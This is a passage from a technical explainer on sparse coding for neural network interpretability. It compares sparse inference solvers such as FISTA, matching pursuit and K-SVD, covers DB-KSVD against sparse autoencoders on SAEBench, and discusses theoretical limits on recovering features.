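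The difference can be much larger on harder problems. When Beck and Teboulle sharpened a blurred photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective value in 100 steps than ISTA did in 1,000. In a noiseless test with no penalty, ISTA needed 10,000 steps to match FISTA's result at step 275. They had chosen problems in which the smallest eigenvalue was close to zero, which makes gradient methods slow, and the smallest eigenvalue of DᵀD is exactly zero when the dictionary is overcomplete.

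### The locally competitive algorithm

The locally competitive algorithm minimises the same objective with a system modelled on a circuit of neurons. Each atom has an internal value uᵢ, and its coefficient αᵢ is uᵢ after soft thresholding by λ. The internal value changes continuously at a rate proportional to

Dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Dᵢ·Dⱼ)αⱼ.

The first term drives the atom in proportion to its match with the activation. The second makes the internal value decay. The third is the competition: each active atom suppresses the others in proportion to how similar they are to it, while inactive atoms have no influence because their coefficients are zero. (An active atom with a positive coefficient encourages atoms that point away from it, since their dot product is negative.)

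In the example, the horizontal atom receives a drive of 1. Once the diagonal atom has reached 1.214, it suppresses the horizontal atom by 0.707 × 1.214 ≈ 0.859. That leaves an internal value of 0.141, below the threshold of 0.2, so the horizontal coefficient is zero. The vertical coefficient is zero for the same reason. The horizontal and vertical atoms don't affect each other because they are perpendicular.

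When the system settles, each active atom's internal value exceeds its coefficient by λ in magnitude. This is the same condition as the residual check, so the system settles at the L1 solution. An ordinary computer has to simulate the changes in small time steps, and the computation is much like ISTA's. The design is better suited to hardware in which many simple units run at once and communicate only when they are active.

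### Least angle regression: every λ at once

All of these methods solve for one value of λ at a time. Least angle regression, developed in statistics, can compute the solutions for every λ in a single run. It starts with λ so large that every coefficient is zero, then lowers it. The first atom to enter is the one with the largest absolute dot product with x. As its coefficient grows, its dot product with the residual shrinks until a second atom has an equally large one. Both coefficients then change together, in a direction that keeps the two dot products equal, until a third atom's dot product matches theirs. The name refers to these directions, which make equal angles with all the active atoms.

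To produce L1 solutions, the algorithm must also remove an atom from the active set when that atom's coefficient returns to zero, according to *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007). The algorithm must then recompute its direction. Every coefficient is linear in λ between the values at which an atom enters or leaves, so the algorithm only has to find those values.

For x = (1, 0.5), there are two:

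- Above λ = 1.061, the code is empty.
- From 1.061 down to 0.854, only the diagonal atom is active, with coefficient 1.061 − λ.
- Below 0.854, the horizontal atom is active too. Its coefficient is 0.5 − 0.586λ, and the diagonal one is 0.707 − 0.586λ.

These formulas reproduce every row of the table for this activation in the previous section. The vertical atom never enters.

*Least Angle Regression*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, used it to explain why the Lasso and an older stepwise method gave similar results. According to *Rejoinder to "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004), computing the whole path takes about as much work as one ordinary least-squares fit. This makes the method attractive for comparing many values of λ on a few activations. But atoms enter one at a time, so a code with hundreds of active atoms needs hundreds of steps,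 plus more if some leave and return. *A Survey of Numerical Algorithms that can Solve the Lasso Problems* (2023) reports that the method has become less popular for this reason, and that it does not work in every case.

### Matching pursuit: choosing atoms greedily

Matching pursuit drops the L1 penalty and builds up a code one atom at a time:

1. Start with an empty code, so the residual is x.
2. Find the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the residual.
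3. Add that dot product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the same amount of the atom from the residual.
4. Repeat until the code has k active atoms or the residual is small enough.

For x = (1, 1), matching pursuit picks the diagonal atom, which has the largest dot product with x, 1.414. Using that value as the coefficient reproduces x exactly, so the algorithm finishes in one step. Matching pursuit has no L1 penalty to shrink the coefficient to 1.214.

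Matching pursuit doesn't readjust the coefficients of atoms it has already chosen, so it can use more atoms than necessary. For x = (1, 0.5), it first gives the diagonal atom a coefficient of 1.061, which leaves a residual of (0.25, −0.25). The horizontal and vertical atoms now match the residual equally well. If the algorithm takes the horizontal one, with coefficient 0.25, it needs a third step to add −0.25 of the vertical atom, although two atoms would have been enough. In larger problems the algorithm may also return to the same atom many times, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* points out.

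Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting the coefficients of all the chosen atoms after each new choice to minimise the reconstruction error. When it adds the horizontal atom in this example, the refit lowers the diagonal coefficient to 0.707 and sets the horizontal one to 0.5, which reproduces x exactly with two atoms. Refitting leaves the residual perpendicular to every chosen atom, so the algorithm never picks the same one twice. A variant tries each unused atom and picks the one that gives the smallest error after refitting. In the experience of Mairal and his co-authors, this gives slightly better approximations.

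Refitting corrects the coefficients but does not remove a badly chosen atom. Consider a three-dimensional layer and the atoms A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (2, 2, 1)/3. Suppose the network adds A and B at strength 1, producing x = (1, 1, 0). The dot products with x are 1 for A, 1 for B and 4/3 for C, so both versions of matching pursuit choose C first. If k = 2, orthogonal matching pursuit can then add only one of the correct atoms. If it adds A, the refit gives coefficients of 1.2 for C and 0.2 for A, with an error of 0.1, although A and B together would have given no error. Someone reading this code would wrongly conclude that C was strongly present and B was absent.

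With a third step, orthogonal matching pursuit would add B, and the refit would then set C's coefficient to exactly zero. So the mistake is permanent only if the limit on k stops the algorithm before that step.

The best code under the L1 penalty also includes C in this case. At λ = 0.2, it has 0.4 of A, 0.4 of B and 0.6 of C. For λ below ⅓, C's coefficient is 3λ, so it shrinks as λ falls but reaches zero only when λ does. Neither approach therefore guarantees finding the right atoms when a third atom lies between two that are often active together.

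### Cost and exact zeros

For all of these solvers except the locally competitive algorithm, most of the computation in each step is usually spent on the product Dᵀr, which compares the residual with every atom. For the dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, this product takes about 2.1 million multiplications. For every activation vector, a hundred steps of FISTA would therefore need at least 210 million multiplications, and choosing 20 atoms by matching pursuit would need about 42 million. A sparse autoencoder's encoder makes only one such comparison, using its own weights, which takes about 2.1 million.

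| Solver | What sets the sparsity | Work in each step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | λ | products with D and Dᵀ | often many |
| FISTA | λ | the same | usually far fewer |
| Locally competitive algorithm | λ | suppression by the active atoms | many small time steps |
| Least angle regression | every λ in turn | product with Dᵀ and a small linear system | one for each entry or exit |
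| Matching pursuit | k, or a target error | product with Dᵀ | k or more |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | k, or a target error | the same, plus a refit | k |

Orthogonal matching pursuit can refit its k coefficients in about k² operations by reusing the matrix factorisation from the previous step. Solving for them from scratch takes on the order of k³ operations.

All six methods produce exact zeros, so counting the active atoms needs no cutoff. For ISTA and FISTA, the count is reliable only after enough steps. In the example above, ISTA gives a sparsity level of 3 after 28 steps and 1 after 29 steps.

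Ordinary gradient descent on the L1 objective does not reliably set coefficients to exactly zero. For example, if a single atom has a dot product of 0.15 and λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is zero, but gradient descent with a step size of ½ jumps back and forth between about −0.02 and 0.17. This happens because the penalty's slope changes sign at zero without getting smaller. Shorter steps shrink the jumps, but the coefficient still hovers around zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold below which an atom counts as inactive. O'Neill and colleagues describe a gradient update of this kind for their sparse coding baseline.

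### Inference-time optimisation

A solver can use any dictionary, however it was obtained. Inference-time optimisation keeps the dictionary of a trained sparse autoencoder, discards the encoder and solves for new coefficients for each activation. This needs no further training but takes more computation per input. It also separates the effect of the dictionary from that of the encoder, since any difference between two dictionaries used with the same solver comes from their atoms.

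Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024) reported an early test on language models. The team wanted nonnegative coefficients and an algorithm that ran well on graphics processors. Orthogonal matching pursuit suited these processors poorly because its exact refits rely on matrix factorisations, which work sequentially. The team instead used gradient pursuit, which chooses atoms in the same greedy way but replaces the exact refit with one gradient step on all the chosen coefficients, then sets any negative ones to zero. The dot products computed when choosing an atom also give the gradient. If g holds those dot products for the chosen atoms and zeros elsewhere, the step size that reduces the error most is (Dg·r)/‖Dg‖².

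The team applied this to dictionaries from autoencoders trained with different L1 penalties on a one-layer language model's activations. They replaced each original activation in the model with its reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained. At a given number of active atoms, the new coefficients preserved clearly more of that performance than the encoders' coefficients did. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly.

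More surprisingly, the best dictionary came from an autoencoder that averaged 99 active atoms, and it did best even when the solver could use far fewer. Dictionaries trained to be sparser did worse, even at the sparsity levels they were trained for. The same pattern appeared when the team kept only the encoder's largest coefficients. With 20 active atoms, a dictionary trained with roughly 100 did better than one trained for 20. The team saw similar patterns in larger models and suggested that it may be better to train with more active atoms than one wants and reduce the number afterwards. In their setup, the λ that produced the best dictionary differed from the λ that gave the most readable codes.

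Better reconstruction does not show that the solver found the right features. For one atom the team examined closely, the solver and the encoder agreed well when the atom was strongly active, but their weak activations were almost uncorrelated. The team could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the two methods detected differently. They inspected a few atoms by hand and found no obvious difference in how interpretable the activations were, but that sample is too small to settle the question.

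A solver that is too powerful might also extract patterns that the network itself cannot use, because the network is unlikely to run an iterative algorithm on its own activations. Google DeepMind gives this as Anthropic's reason for choosing sparse autoencoders over stronger dictionary learning methods. The DeepMind team thought the risk was smaller for inference-time optimisation, because an autoencoder with a simple encoder had already determined the atoms.

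Work from 2026 gives this concern some support when the solver is used during training. *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, found that autoencoders with a matching pursuit encoder exploit the noise that superposition creates. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's Claude worked on the same benchmark, and one improvement it found was adding a single ISTA-like correction step to the encoder. With more than three steps, the autoencoders tended to reconstruct the activations better but track the true features less well. The benefit of the single step has not clearly carried over to language models.

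Solving for each activation separately is now computationally feasible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. They also used FISTA to learn that dictionary, rather than taking it from an autoencoder.

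## Learning the dictionary by alternating two steps

Solving for the coefficients requires a dictionary, and improving the dictionary requires coefficients. Sparse coding starts with a guess and improves each in turn:

1. Initialise D with random directions, or with activation vectors taken from the data, and scale each atom to length one.
2. Run sparse inference on a batch of activation vectors, with D fixed.
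3. Improve the atoms while the coefficients, or at least their pattern of zeros, stay fixed. This is the dictionary update.
4. Rescale every atom to length one.
5. Go back to step 2, with the same batch or a new one, until the cost stops falling.

### Two convex halves

Sparse inference is convex, as the previous sections explained, and so is the dictionary update. With the codes A fixed, the residuals X − DA change linearly with D, so their squared length is a convex function of D. Limiting each atom to length at most one also restricts D to a convex set. Neither step on its own can therefore get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

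The joint problem is not convex, because D and A are multiplied together. A case with one dimension, one atom and one activation, x = 1, shows this. With λ = 0.2, the objective is 0.18 both for an atom of 1 with a coefficient of 0.8 and for an atom of −1 with a coefficient of −0.8. Halfway between these two solutions, the atom and the coefficient are both zero and the objective is 0.5. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

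A dictionary with m atoms has m! × 2ᵐ equivalent versions, because its atoms can be reordered and their signs flipped. The average of two versions is usually a bad dictionary. Any of the versions will do, but a non-convex problem can also have worse solutions where the loop gets stuck.

If both steps are solved exactly, neither can raise the cost, and the cost can't go below zero, so it must level off. But it may level off at a partial minimum, where changing D or A alone doesn't lower the cost but changing both would. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for autoencoders. Two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. One atom is active for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second atom is never active. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1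 in total. Moving the shared reconstruction towards one feature adds more error on the other than it removes from the first. Two atoms at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give zero error.

The alternating loop can get stuck. Suppose coefficients can't be negative, the first atom is (1, 1)/√2, and the second points the opposite way. The solver never selects the second atom, and a least-squares update leaves the first unchanged.

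Tang and colleagues prove that traps like this are common. Roughly, if an encoder can divide the features among the atoms so that at least one atom responds to several features, then a partial minimum exists with exactly that division. The proof assumes that features are so rare that they hardly ever occur together, and it leaves out the L1 penalty.

The starting dictionary can therefore affect which atoms the method learns. Paulo and Belrose found that copies of the same sparse autoencoder trained from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features (cited in Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). Autoencoder training adjusts all the weights at once instead of alternating, but it involves the same kind of non-convex problem. Running the alternating steps from several starts and keeping the dictionary with the lowest objective value helps avoid the worst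 local minima, though that dictionary may not be the one closest to the network's features.

### Three ways to update the atoms

The simplest update is a gradient step. Let R = X − DA be the matrix of residuals. The step replaces D with

D + ηRAᵀ,

which moves each atom towards the residuals of the samples that use it, in proportion to its coefficients. Olshausen and Field updated their image patterns this way. The researcher has to choose the step size η, and a single step goes only part of the way to the best dictionary for the current codes.

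Least squares goes the whole way. If the length limit is ignored, the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error for fixed codes is

D = XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

This update is known as the method of optimal directions. It requires inverting an m-by-m matrix, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, considered nearly impractical for very large dictionaries. Mairal and colleagues avoid the inverse by solving for one atom at a time and scaling any atom longer than one back to length one. Their method has no step size to tune, and because each update starts from the previous dictionary, a single pass through the atoms is usually enough. The part of the reconstruction error that depends on D involves the samples and their codes only through the matrices XAᵀ and AAᵀ, so an online algorithm can keep running totals of both and discard the samples.

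K-SVD, the third update, changes an atom and its coefficients together. For atom i:

1. Find the samples whose coefficient for atom i is not zero.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from these samples. The remainders form the columns of a matrix E.
3. Find the single direction and the row of coefficients whose product comes closest to E. This is the best rank-one approximation, and the singular value decomposition (the "SVD" in the name) gives it directly.
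4. Replace atom i and its non-zero coefficients with the result, then move on to the next atom.

The first step preserves sparsity. Fitting atom i to every sample would generally give it a non-zero coefficient in all of them.

Suppose two samples share the atom (1, 0), and subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves remainders of (2, 1) and (1, 2). The best coefficients for the current atom are 2 and 1, which leave errors of (0, 1) and (0, 2) and a total squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. The direction that best fits both remainders is (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them. Its dot product with each is 3/√2, so it accounts for 4.5 of each remainder's squared length of 5. This leaves a squared error of 0.5 per sample, and the total falls from 5 to 1.

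The other two updates do less well on the same samples:

| Update | New atom, before rescaling | Coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 5 |
| gradient step, η = 0.1 | (1, 0.4) | 2 and 1 | 2.6 |
| least squares | (1, 0.8) | 2 and 1 | 1.8 |
| K-SVD | (0.707, 0.707) | 2.121 and 2.121 | 1 |

Least squares does worse because it keeps coefficients that suited the old atom. Solving for the coefficients again reduces its error to 1.10, and another round of both steps reduces it to 1.001. Alternation therefore reaches K-SVD's answer here too, but K-SVD needs only one update. K-SVD also uses the corrected coefficients to fit later atoms in the same pass, which improves those fits.

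K-SVD generalises K-means clustering. If each sample may use only one atom, with a coefficient fixed at 1, each updated atom is the mean of the samples assigned to it.

K-SVD's refit ignores the L1 penalty, so the method suits the version of the problem that limits each code to k active atoms. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* lists it among the most popular methods for that version. Aharon and colleagues paired it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver that can return a worse code than the previous round's, so the error could rise. Keeping the old code whenever it is better prevents this, but they never needed to do so in their experiments.

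They also found that the atom updates could not replace sparse inference, because repeating the updates alone would never let a sample start using a different atom, and the algorithm would soon get stuck.

To test whether K-SVD could recover a known dictionary of 50 atoms, Aharon and colleagues generated 1,500 samples in 20 dimensions. Each sample was a random mixture of three atoms, with varying amounts of noise. Starting from a dictionary made of data samples, K-SVD found more of the true atoms in 80 rounds than a method that used gradient updates. The gradient method came closer to K-SVD with a smaller dictionary and more rounds.

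### Replacing unused atoms

An atom that no sample uses receives no gradient, and K-SVD has no samples to fit it to. An unused atom also makes AAᵀ impossible to invert. The atom can return to use only if changes to other atoms lead the solver to select it. Until then, the dictionary effectively has fewer than m atoms.

Aharon and colleagues replace such an atom with the sample that the dictionary currently reconstructs worst, scaled to length one. In the two-feature trap above, if the unused atom becomes (1, 0), that sample is then coded with it, the next update moves the other atom to (0, 1), and the error falls to zero. They do the same to one of any two atoms that point in nearly the same direction.

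The argument for replacing rarely used atoms assumes that all atoms are about equally important. That is doubtful for language, where some features are far rarer than others, so a rarely used atom may correctly represent a rare feature. Replacing an atom that is never used in a large sample is safer.

Autoencoders also develop inactive atoms, which Bricken and colleagues periodically reset during training. Tang and colleagues tested such resets on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, using an autoencoder with 131,072 atoms. Resetting inactive atoms after the first 5,000 of 30,000 training steps led to a lower final loss than not resetting them. This fits their claim that inactive atoms are a symptom of partial minima, but a lower loss doesn't show that the revived atoms match real features.

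### DB-KSVD: the same loop for millions of activations

Until recently, K-SVD was too slow for language models. Earlier implementations handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. One of them, from *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad), replaced the exact singular value decomposition with a faster approximation and reorganised the sparse inference step. In *DB-KSVD* (short for "double-batch K-SVD"), Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) ran the algorithm on 2.6 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with d = 2,304 dimensions.

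For sparse inference they use plain matching pursuit, whose main cost is the product Dᵀr. Calculating it afresh takes dm multiplications for each atom chosen. But when the algorithm subtracts c times atom Dᵢ from the residual, the dot products change by exactly −c times column i of DᵀD. So DB-KSVD computes two matrices in advance:

- DᵀX, which holds the starting dot products for every sample in the batch
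- DᵀD, which holds the dot products between all pairs of atoms.

Choosing each atom then requires only finding the largest entry and subtracting one column, about m operations. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, recomputing the dot products would take about 189 million multiplications per activation. Using the stored matrices takes about 10 million, nearly all of them to compute that activation's column of DᵀX. Matching pursuit therefore needs little more computation than the single comparison in an autoencoder's encoder.

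The dictionary update is harder to speed up because K-SVD updates atoms one after another. Aharon and colleagues tried updating all of them at once from the same old dictionary, but this gave worse solutions and usually took more than four times as many iterations. DB-KSVD compromises by shuffling the atoms and dividing them into small batches, with one atom for each processor thread. The threads update their atoms simultaneously and share the results before starting the next batch. With 4,096 atoms and 128 threads, a full pass takes 32 batches. Valentin and colleagues report that this hardly slows convergence.

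Updating each atom requires only the leading direction of its matrix E, so a full decomposition is unnecessary. That direction is the leading eigenvector of EEᵀ, a d-by-d matrix whose size does not depend on the number of samples, and an iterative eigenvalue method finds it quickly. In the worked example, EEᵀ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its leading eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2.

The data is also batched. Each pass through the loop uses a new batch of 65,536 activations, so 40 passes cover the 2.6 million. For a given amount of computing time, many passes with small batches worked better than a few with large ones, as long as the batch was at least ten to a hundred times larger than d.

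If b is the batch size, the cost of one pass grows in proportion to

dm(m + b) + d²(kb + m),

where the first term comes from the stored matrices and the second from the atom updates. If m and b are fixed multiples of d and k is small, this is on the order of d³.

With m = 4,096 and k = 20, the full run took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Valentin and colleagues estimate that standard K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days, based on timings from a smaller problem. At m = 4,096, a single batch took 11 seconds with k = 40 but 338 seconds with k = 80, because a larger k gives each atom more samples to fit. The method needs about 80 GB of memory.

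### How SAEBench scores a dictionary

Nobody has a list of Gemma's true features to compare the atoms with, so Valentin and colleagues used SAEBench, a set of eight indirect tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced it together with more than 200 autoencoders of seven types for comparison. DB-KSVD was scored on six of the tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
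| Loss recovered | how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | how well a language model's description of an atom predicts which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | how well one atom, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as a profession or a language |
| Absorption | how often an atom for a general property, such as "starts with S", stays silent because a more specific atom has taken over |
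| Spurious correlation removal | how far switching off a few atoms removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| RAVEL | whether changing atoms can alter one fact and leave related ones alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |

Loss recovered is the only one of the six that directly measures reconstruction. It is 1 if the model predicts text as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, and 0 if it predicts no better than when zeros replace them. If the model's loss were 2 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.4 with reconstructions, the score would be (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 0.95.

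For automated interpretability, a language model first describes an atom from passages that activate it. A language model then reads 14 new passages, four that activate the atom and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 atoms.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the scores into one number because the tests often rank autoencoders differently. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but separated concepts much better.

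### DB-KSVD against autoencoders

With 4,096 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD beat the standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty on every test except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing comparisons. It did about as well as the newer types of autoencoder, except on automated interpretability. The results were similar with 16,384 atoms and on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model. With 16,384 atoms, DB-KSVD did better than almost all the autoencoders on absorption.

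Valentin and colleagues suspect that the weakness in interpretability comes from overlapping atoms. With 4,096 atoms, and especially at low k, many of DB-KSVD's atoms pointed in nearly the same direction as another atom, and a noticeable number were almost exact duplicates. When two atoms are nearly the same, small differences between activations determine which one the solver selects, so a description of either will predict its activity poorly.

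To spread the atoms out, they borrowed the structure of Matryoshka autoencoders. They divided the 4,096 atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and gave each group an equal share of the k active atoms. The first group fits the activations, and each later group fits what the earlier ones leave over. This made the atoms much less alike and improved the scores for automated interpretability and absorption, but slightly lowered those for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal.

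The explanation is plausible but incomplete. With 16,384 atoms, the ordinary DB-KSVD dictionary already had relatively little overlap, and the Matryoshka version did not clearly improve interpretability. The signs of the coefficients may also matter, since DB-KSVD allows negative ones, which can give one atom two unrelated meanings.

The vision results show a different pattern. Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries of 4,096 atoms for two sizes of DINOv2, an image model, from about 1.3 million photographs. DINOv2-S has 384 dimensions and DINOv2-B has 768. In each pair of figures below, the autoencoder comes first and DB-KSVD second:

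| Test | Model | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | DINOv2-S | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.866 / 0.942 |
| Variance explained | DINOv2-B | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.833 / 0.874 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | DINOv2-S | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.924 / 0.861 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | DINOv2-B | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.942 / 0.926 |
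| Automated interpretability | DINOv2-S | 0.781 / 0.796 | 0.723 / 0.817 | 0.694 / 0.803 |
| Automated interpretability | DINOv2-B | 0.794 / 0.804 | 0.797 / 0.802 | 0.778 / 0.803 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the activations better in every case, while the autoencoder always isolated a concept in a single atom better. With five atoms per concept, the difference in probing scores almost disappeared, at 0.972 and 0.969 for DINOv2-B with k = 32.

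DB-KSVD also had the higher interpretability scores here, but on a different test from the one used for language. This test covered only the 100 atoms with the greatest variance, and it flipped the sign of any atom whose coefficients were mostly negative. The reconstruction comparison may also favour DB-KSVD. Both dictionaries used matching pursuit to find their coefficients, which keeps differences between encoders from affecting the result, but only DB-KSVD had learned its atoms with that solver.

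### Do autoencoders already find strong solutions?

DB-KSVD and sparse autoencoders are very different algorithms, but they reached similar scores. Valentin and colleagues infer that sparse autoencoders already find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, and that both methods may be close to the limit of what is possible on these tests. If poor optimisation were badly holding autoencoders back, a different optimiser would probably beat them clearly, but DB-KSVD did not do so on language models.

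The argument depends on the tests distinguishing a good dictionary from an excellent one, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench gives reason to doubt that they can. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, but almost all the autoencoders scored above 0.99 at detecting single features in a sparse probing test with 16 atoms. Dictionaries can therefore get nearly the same score even when they differ a good deal in how well they recover the features and all are far from perfect.

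Spurious correlation removal did worse. It ranked a perfect dictionary with perfect coefficients below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, and Chanin recommends against using it. Small differences on the other tests can be noise. For a single run of each dictionary, Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference at about 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one atom.

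The SAEBench autoencoders also trained on far more data, 500 million tokens, which is about 190 times as many as DB-KSVD used. DB-KSVD's scores are impressive for so little data, and its reconstruction error had levelled off after roughly 1.3 million activations. But a feature present in one token per million would appear only two or three times in its training set, too rarely to affect the average error much or to give an atom a reliable direction. Valentin and colleagues leave open whether millions of samples are enough.

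The largest dictionary in the DB-KSVD tests had 16,384 atoms, compared with 34 million for the largest autoencoder in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. With 34 million atoms, DᵀD would have more than 10¹⁵ entries, so the shortcut that makes DB-KSVD fast would be impractical in its present form. The 8-minute run was compared with older versions of K-SVD, so it does not establish that DB-KSVD is faster than training an autoencoder of the same quality.

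## How many dimensions, atoms and samples recovery needs

If two very different algorithms get similar scores, the data may be limiting recovery rather than the algorithms. Recovery can fail in two ways. Even if the true feature directions are known, an activation may have more than one sparse code, a problem Barin-Pacela and colleagues call code-level identifiability. If the directions are unknown, several dictionaries may reproduce the same activations equally sparsely, which they call dictionary identifiability. Most of the theorems assume that the dictionary has exactly as many atoms as features, so m stands for both numbers here unless stated otherwise.

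A low reconstruction error does not show that either problem has been solved. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without identifying the underlying directions.

### Spark: when only one sparse code fits

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with non-zero weights, is zero. The three colour arrows, for example, have a spark of 3. The uniqueness condition from the first section, that D never maps a non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries to zero, holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k.

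Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d + 1, and k can be at most d/2. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that if the entries of D are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and d is at least 2k, the spark condition holds with probability one. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of d = 2,304, that would allow up to 1,152 active atoms.

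This figure is too optimistic to use in practice. The spark condition rules out two codes that produce exactly the same activation, but two very different codes may still produce nearly the same activation, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable. Finding the unique code could also require trying every combination of atoms, and even checking whether a given dictionary satisfies the condition is NP-hard.

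### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that also limits the effect of noise. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most s non-zero entries. With s = 2k and a small δ, the dictionary roughly preserves the distance between any two codes with k active atoms, so different codes give clearly different activations.

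For s = 2, two atoms of length one with cosine similarity ρ and weights v₁ and v₂ add up to a vector of squared length v₁² + v₂² + 2ρv₁v₂. This lies between 1 − |ρ| and 1 + |ρ| times v₁² + v₂², so the smallest possible δ is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms. For larger s, the smallest δ depends on how whole groups of atoms overlap.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites the standard result that L1 minimisation recovers the code stably if the restricted isometry constant of order 2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.414. "Stably" means that small noise in x causes only a small error in α.

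Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, shows how many dimensions recovery needs. Garg and colleagues state the classical theorem that, for d of order k log(m/k), some dictionary lets L1 minimisation exactly recover every code with at most k active atoms. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries allows this with high probability. L1 minimisation chooses the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x, which is what the sparse coding objective does as λ shrinks to zero.

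The formula reflects the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m, which is very roughly (m/k)ᵏ and has logarithm k log(m/k). The required d therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of features in the dictionary, but nearly proportionally with the number active per input. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. Many language models have layers several times wider than that.

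However, this calculation leaves out the constant in front of the formula. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports that the exact constant is not known in general, and its simulations cover values from 0.2 to 5. With a constant of 5, the same example would need about 4,600 dimensions, more than the 4,096 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues give as a typical width.

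### Reading features off with dot products

A linear readout estimates each feature's strength as the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector, called a probe. Linear readouts need far more dimensions than L1 minimisation does. Garg and colleagues proved that for such probes to read every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k features are active, order k² log m dimensions are enough and order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. With the constants dropped, the lower bound is about 20,000 dimensions for a million features with 100 active, compared with 920 for nonlinear recovery.

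The figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation, because the lower bound holds only for error tolerances above √5 × k^(3/2)/√m. This threshold is about 2.2 in the example, but feature strengths range from −1 to 1, so even a probe that always returned zero would be off by at most 1. With ten active features instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.07. Linear readout then needs about 500 dimensions and nonlinear recovery about 115, so the gap remains but is smaller.

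The factor of k² comes from the worst case. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in absolute value. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and all shift a probe's reading in the same direction, they change it by about 2, enough to swamp the feature the probe is meant to measure. If their signs are random, most of the interference cancels and the change is about 0.2. Guarding against the worst case requires cosines of order 1/k, and therefore d of order k², while random signs require only cosines of order 1/√k, and d of order k.

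Vompa makes the typical case precise for random dictionaries. For any one set of k active features with strengths between −1 and 1, and without noise, linear readout has an error below ε on every feature, with a failure probability of at most p, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p).

The number of dimensions needed grows as k log m, but the constant is large. With a million features, 100 of them active, an allowed error of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 1,400 for k ln m alone. The formula is conservative by design, but in Vompa's simulations a closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. Real features that tend to occur together may also have related directions, in which case their interference might not cancel.

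Garg and colleagues show that linear readout requires each feature's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The feature directions themselves need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. For example, two features stored along (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 are only 45° apart, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, √2) read both perfectly. A good probe for a feature can therefore point in a quite different direction from the atom that represents it. With many more features than dimensions, though, no set of probes can avoid interference entirely. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe, as the encoders of sparse autoencoders do, does not help much.

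### Coherence and the Welch bound

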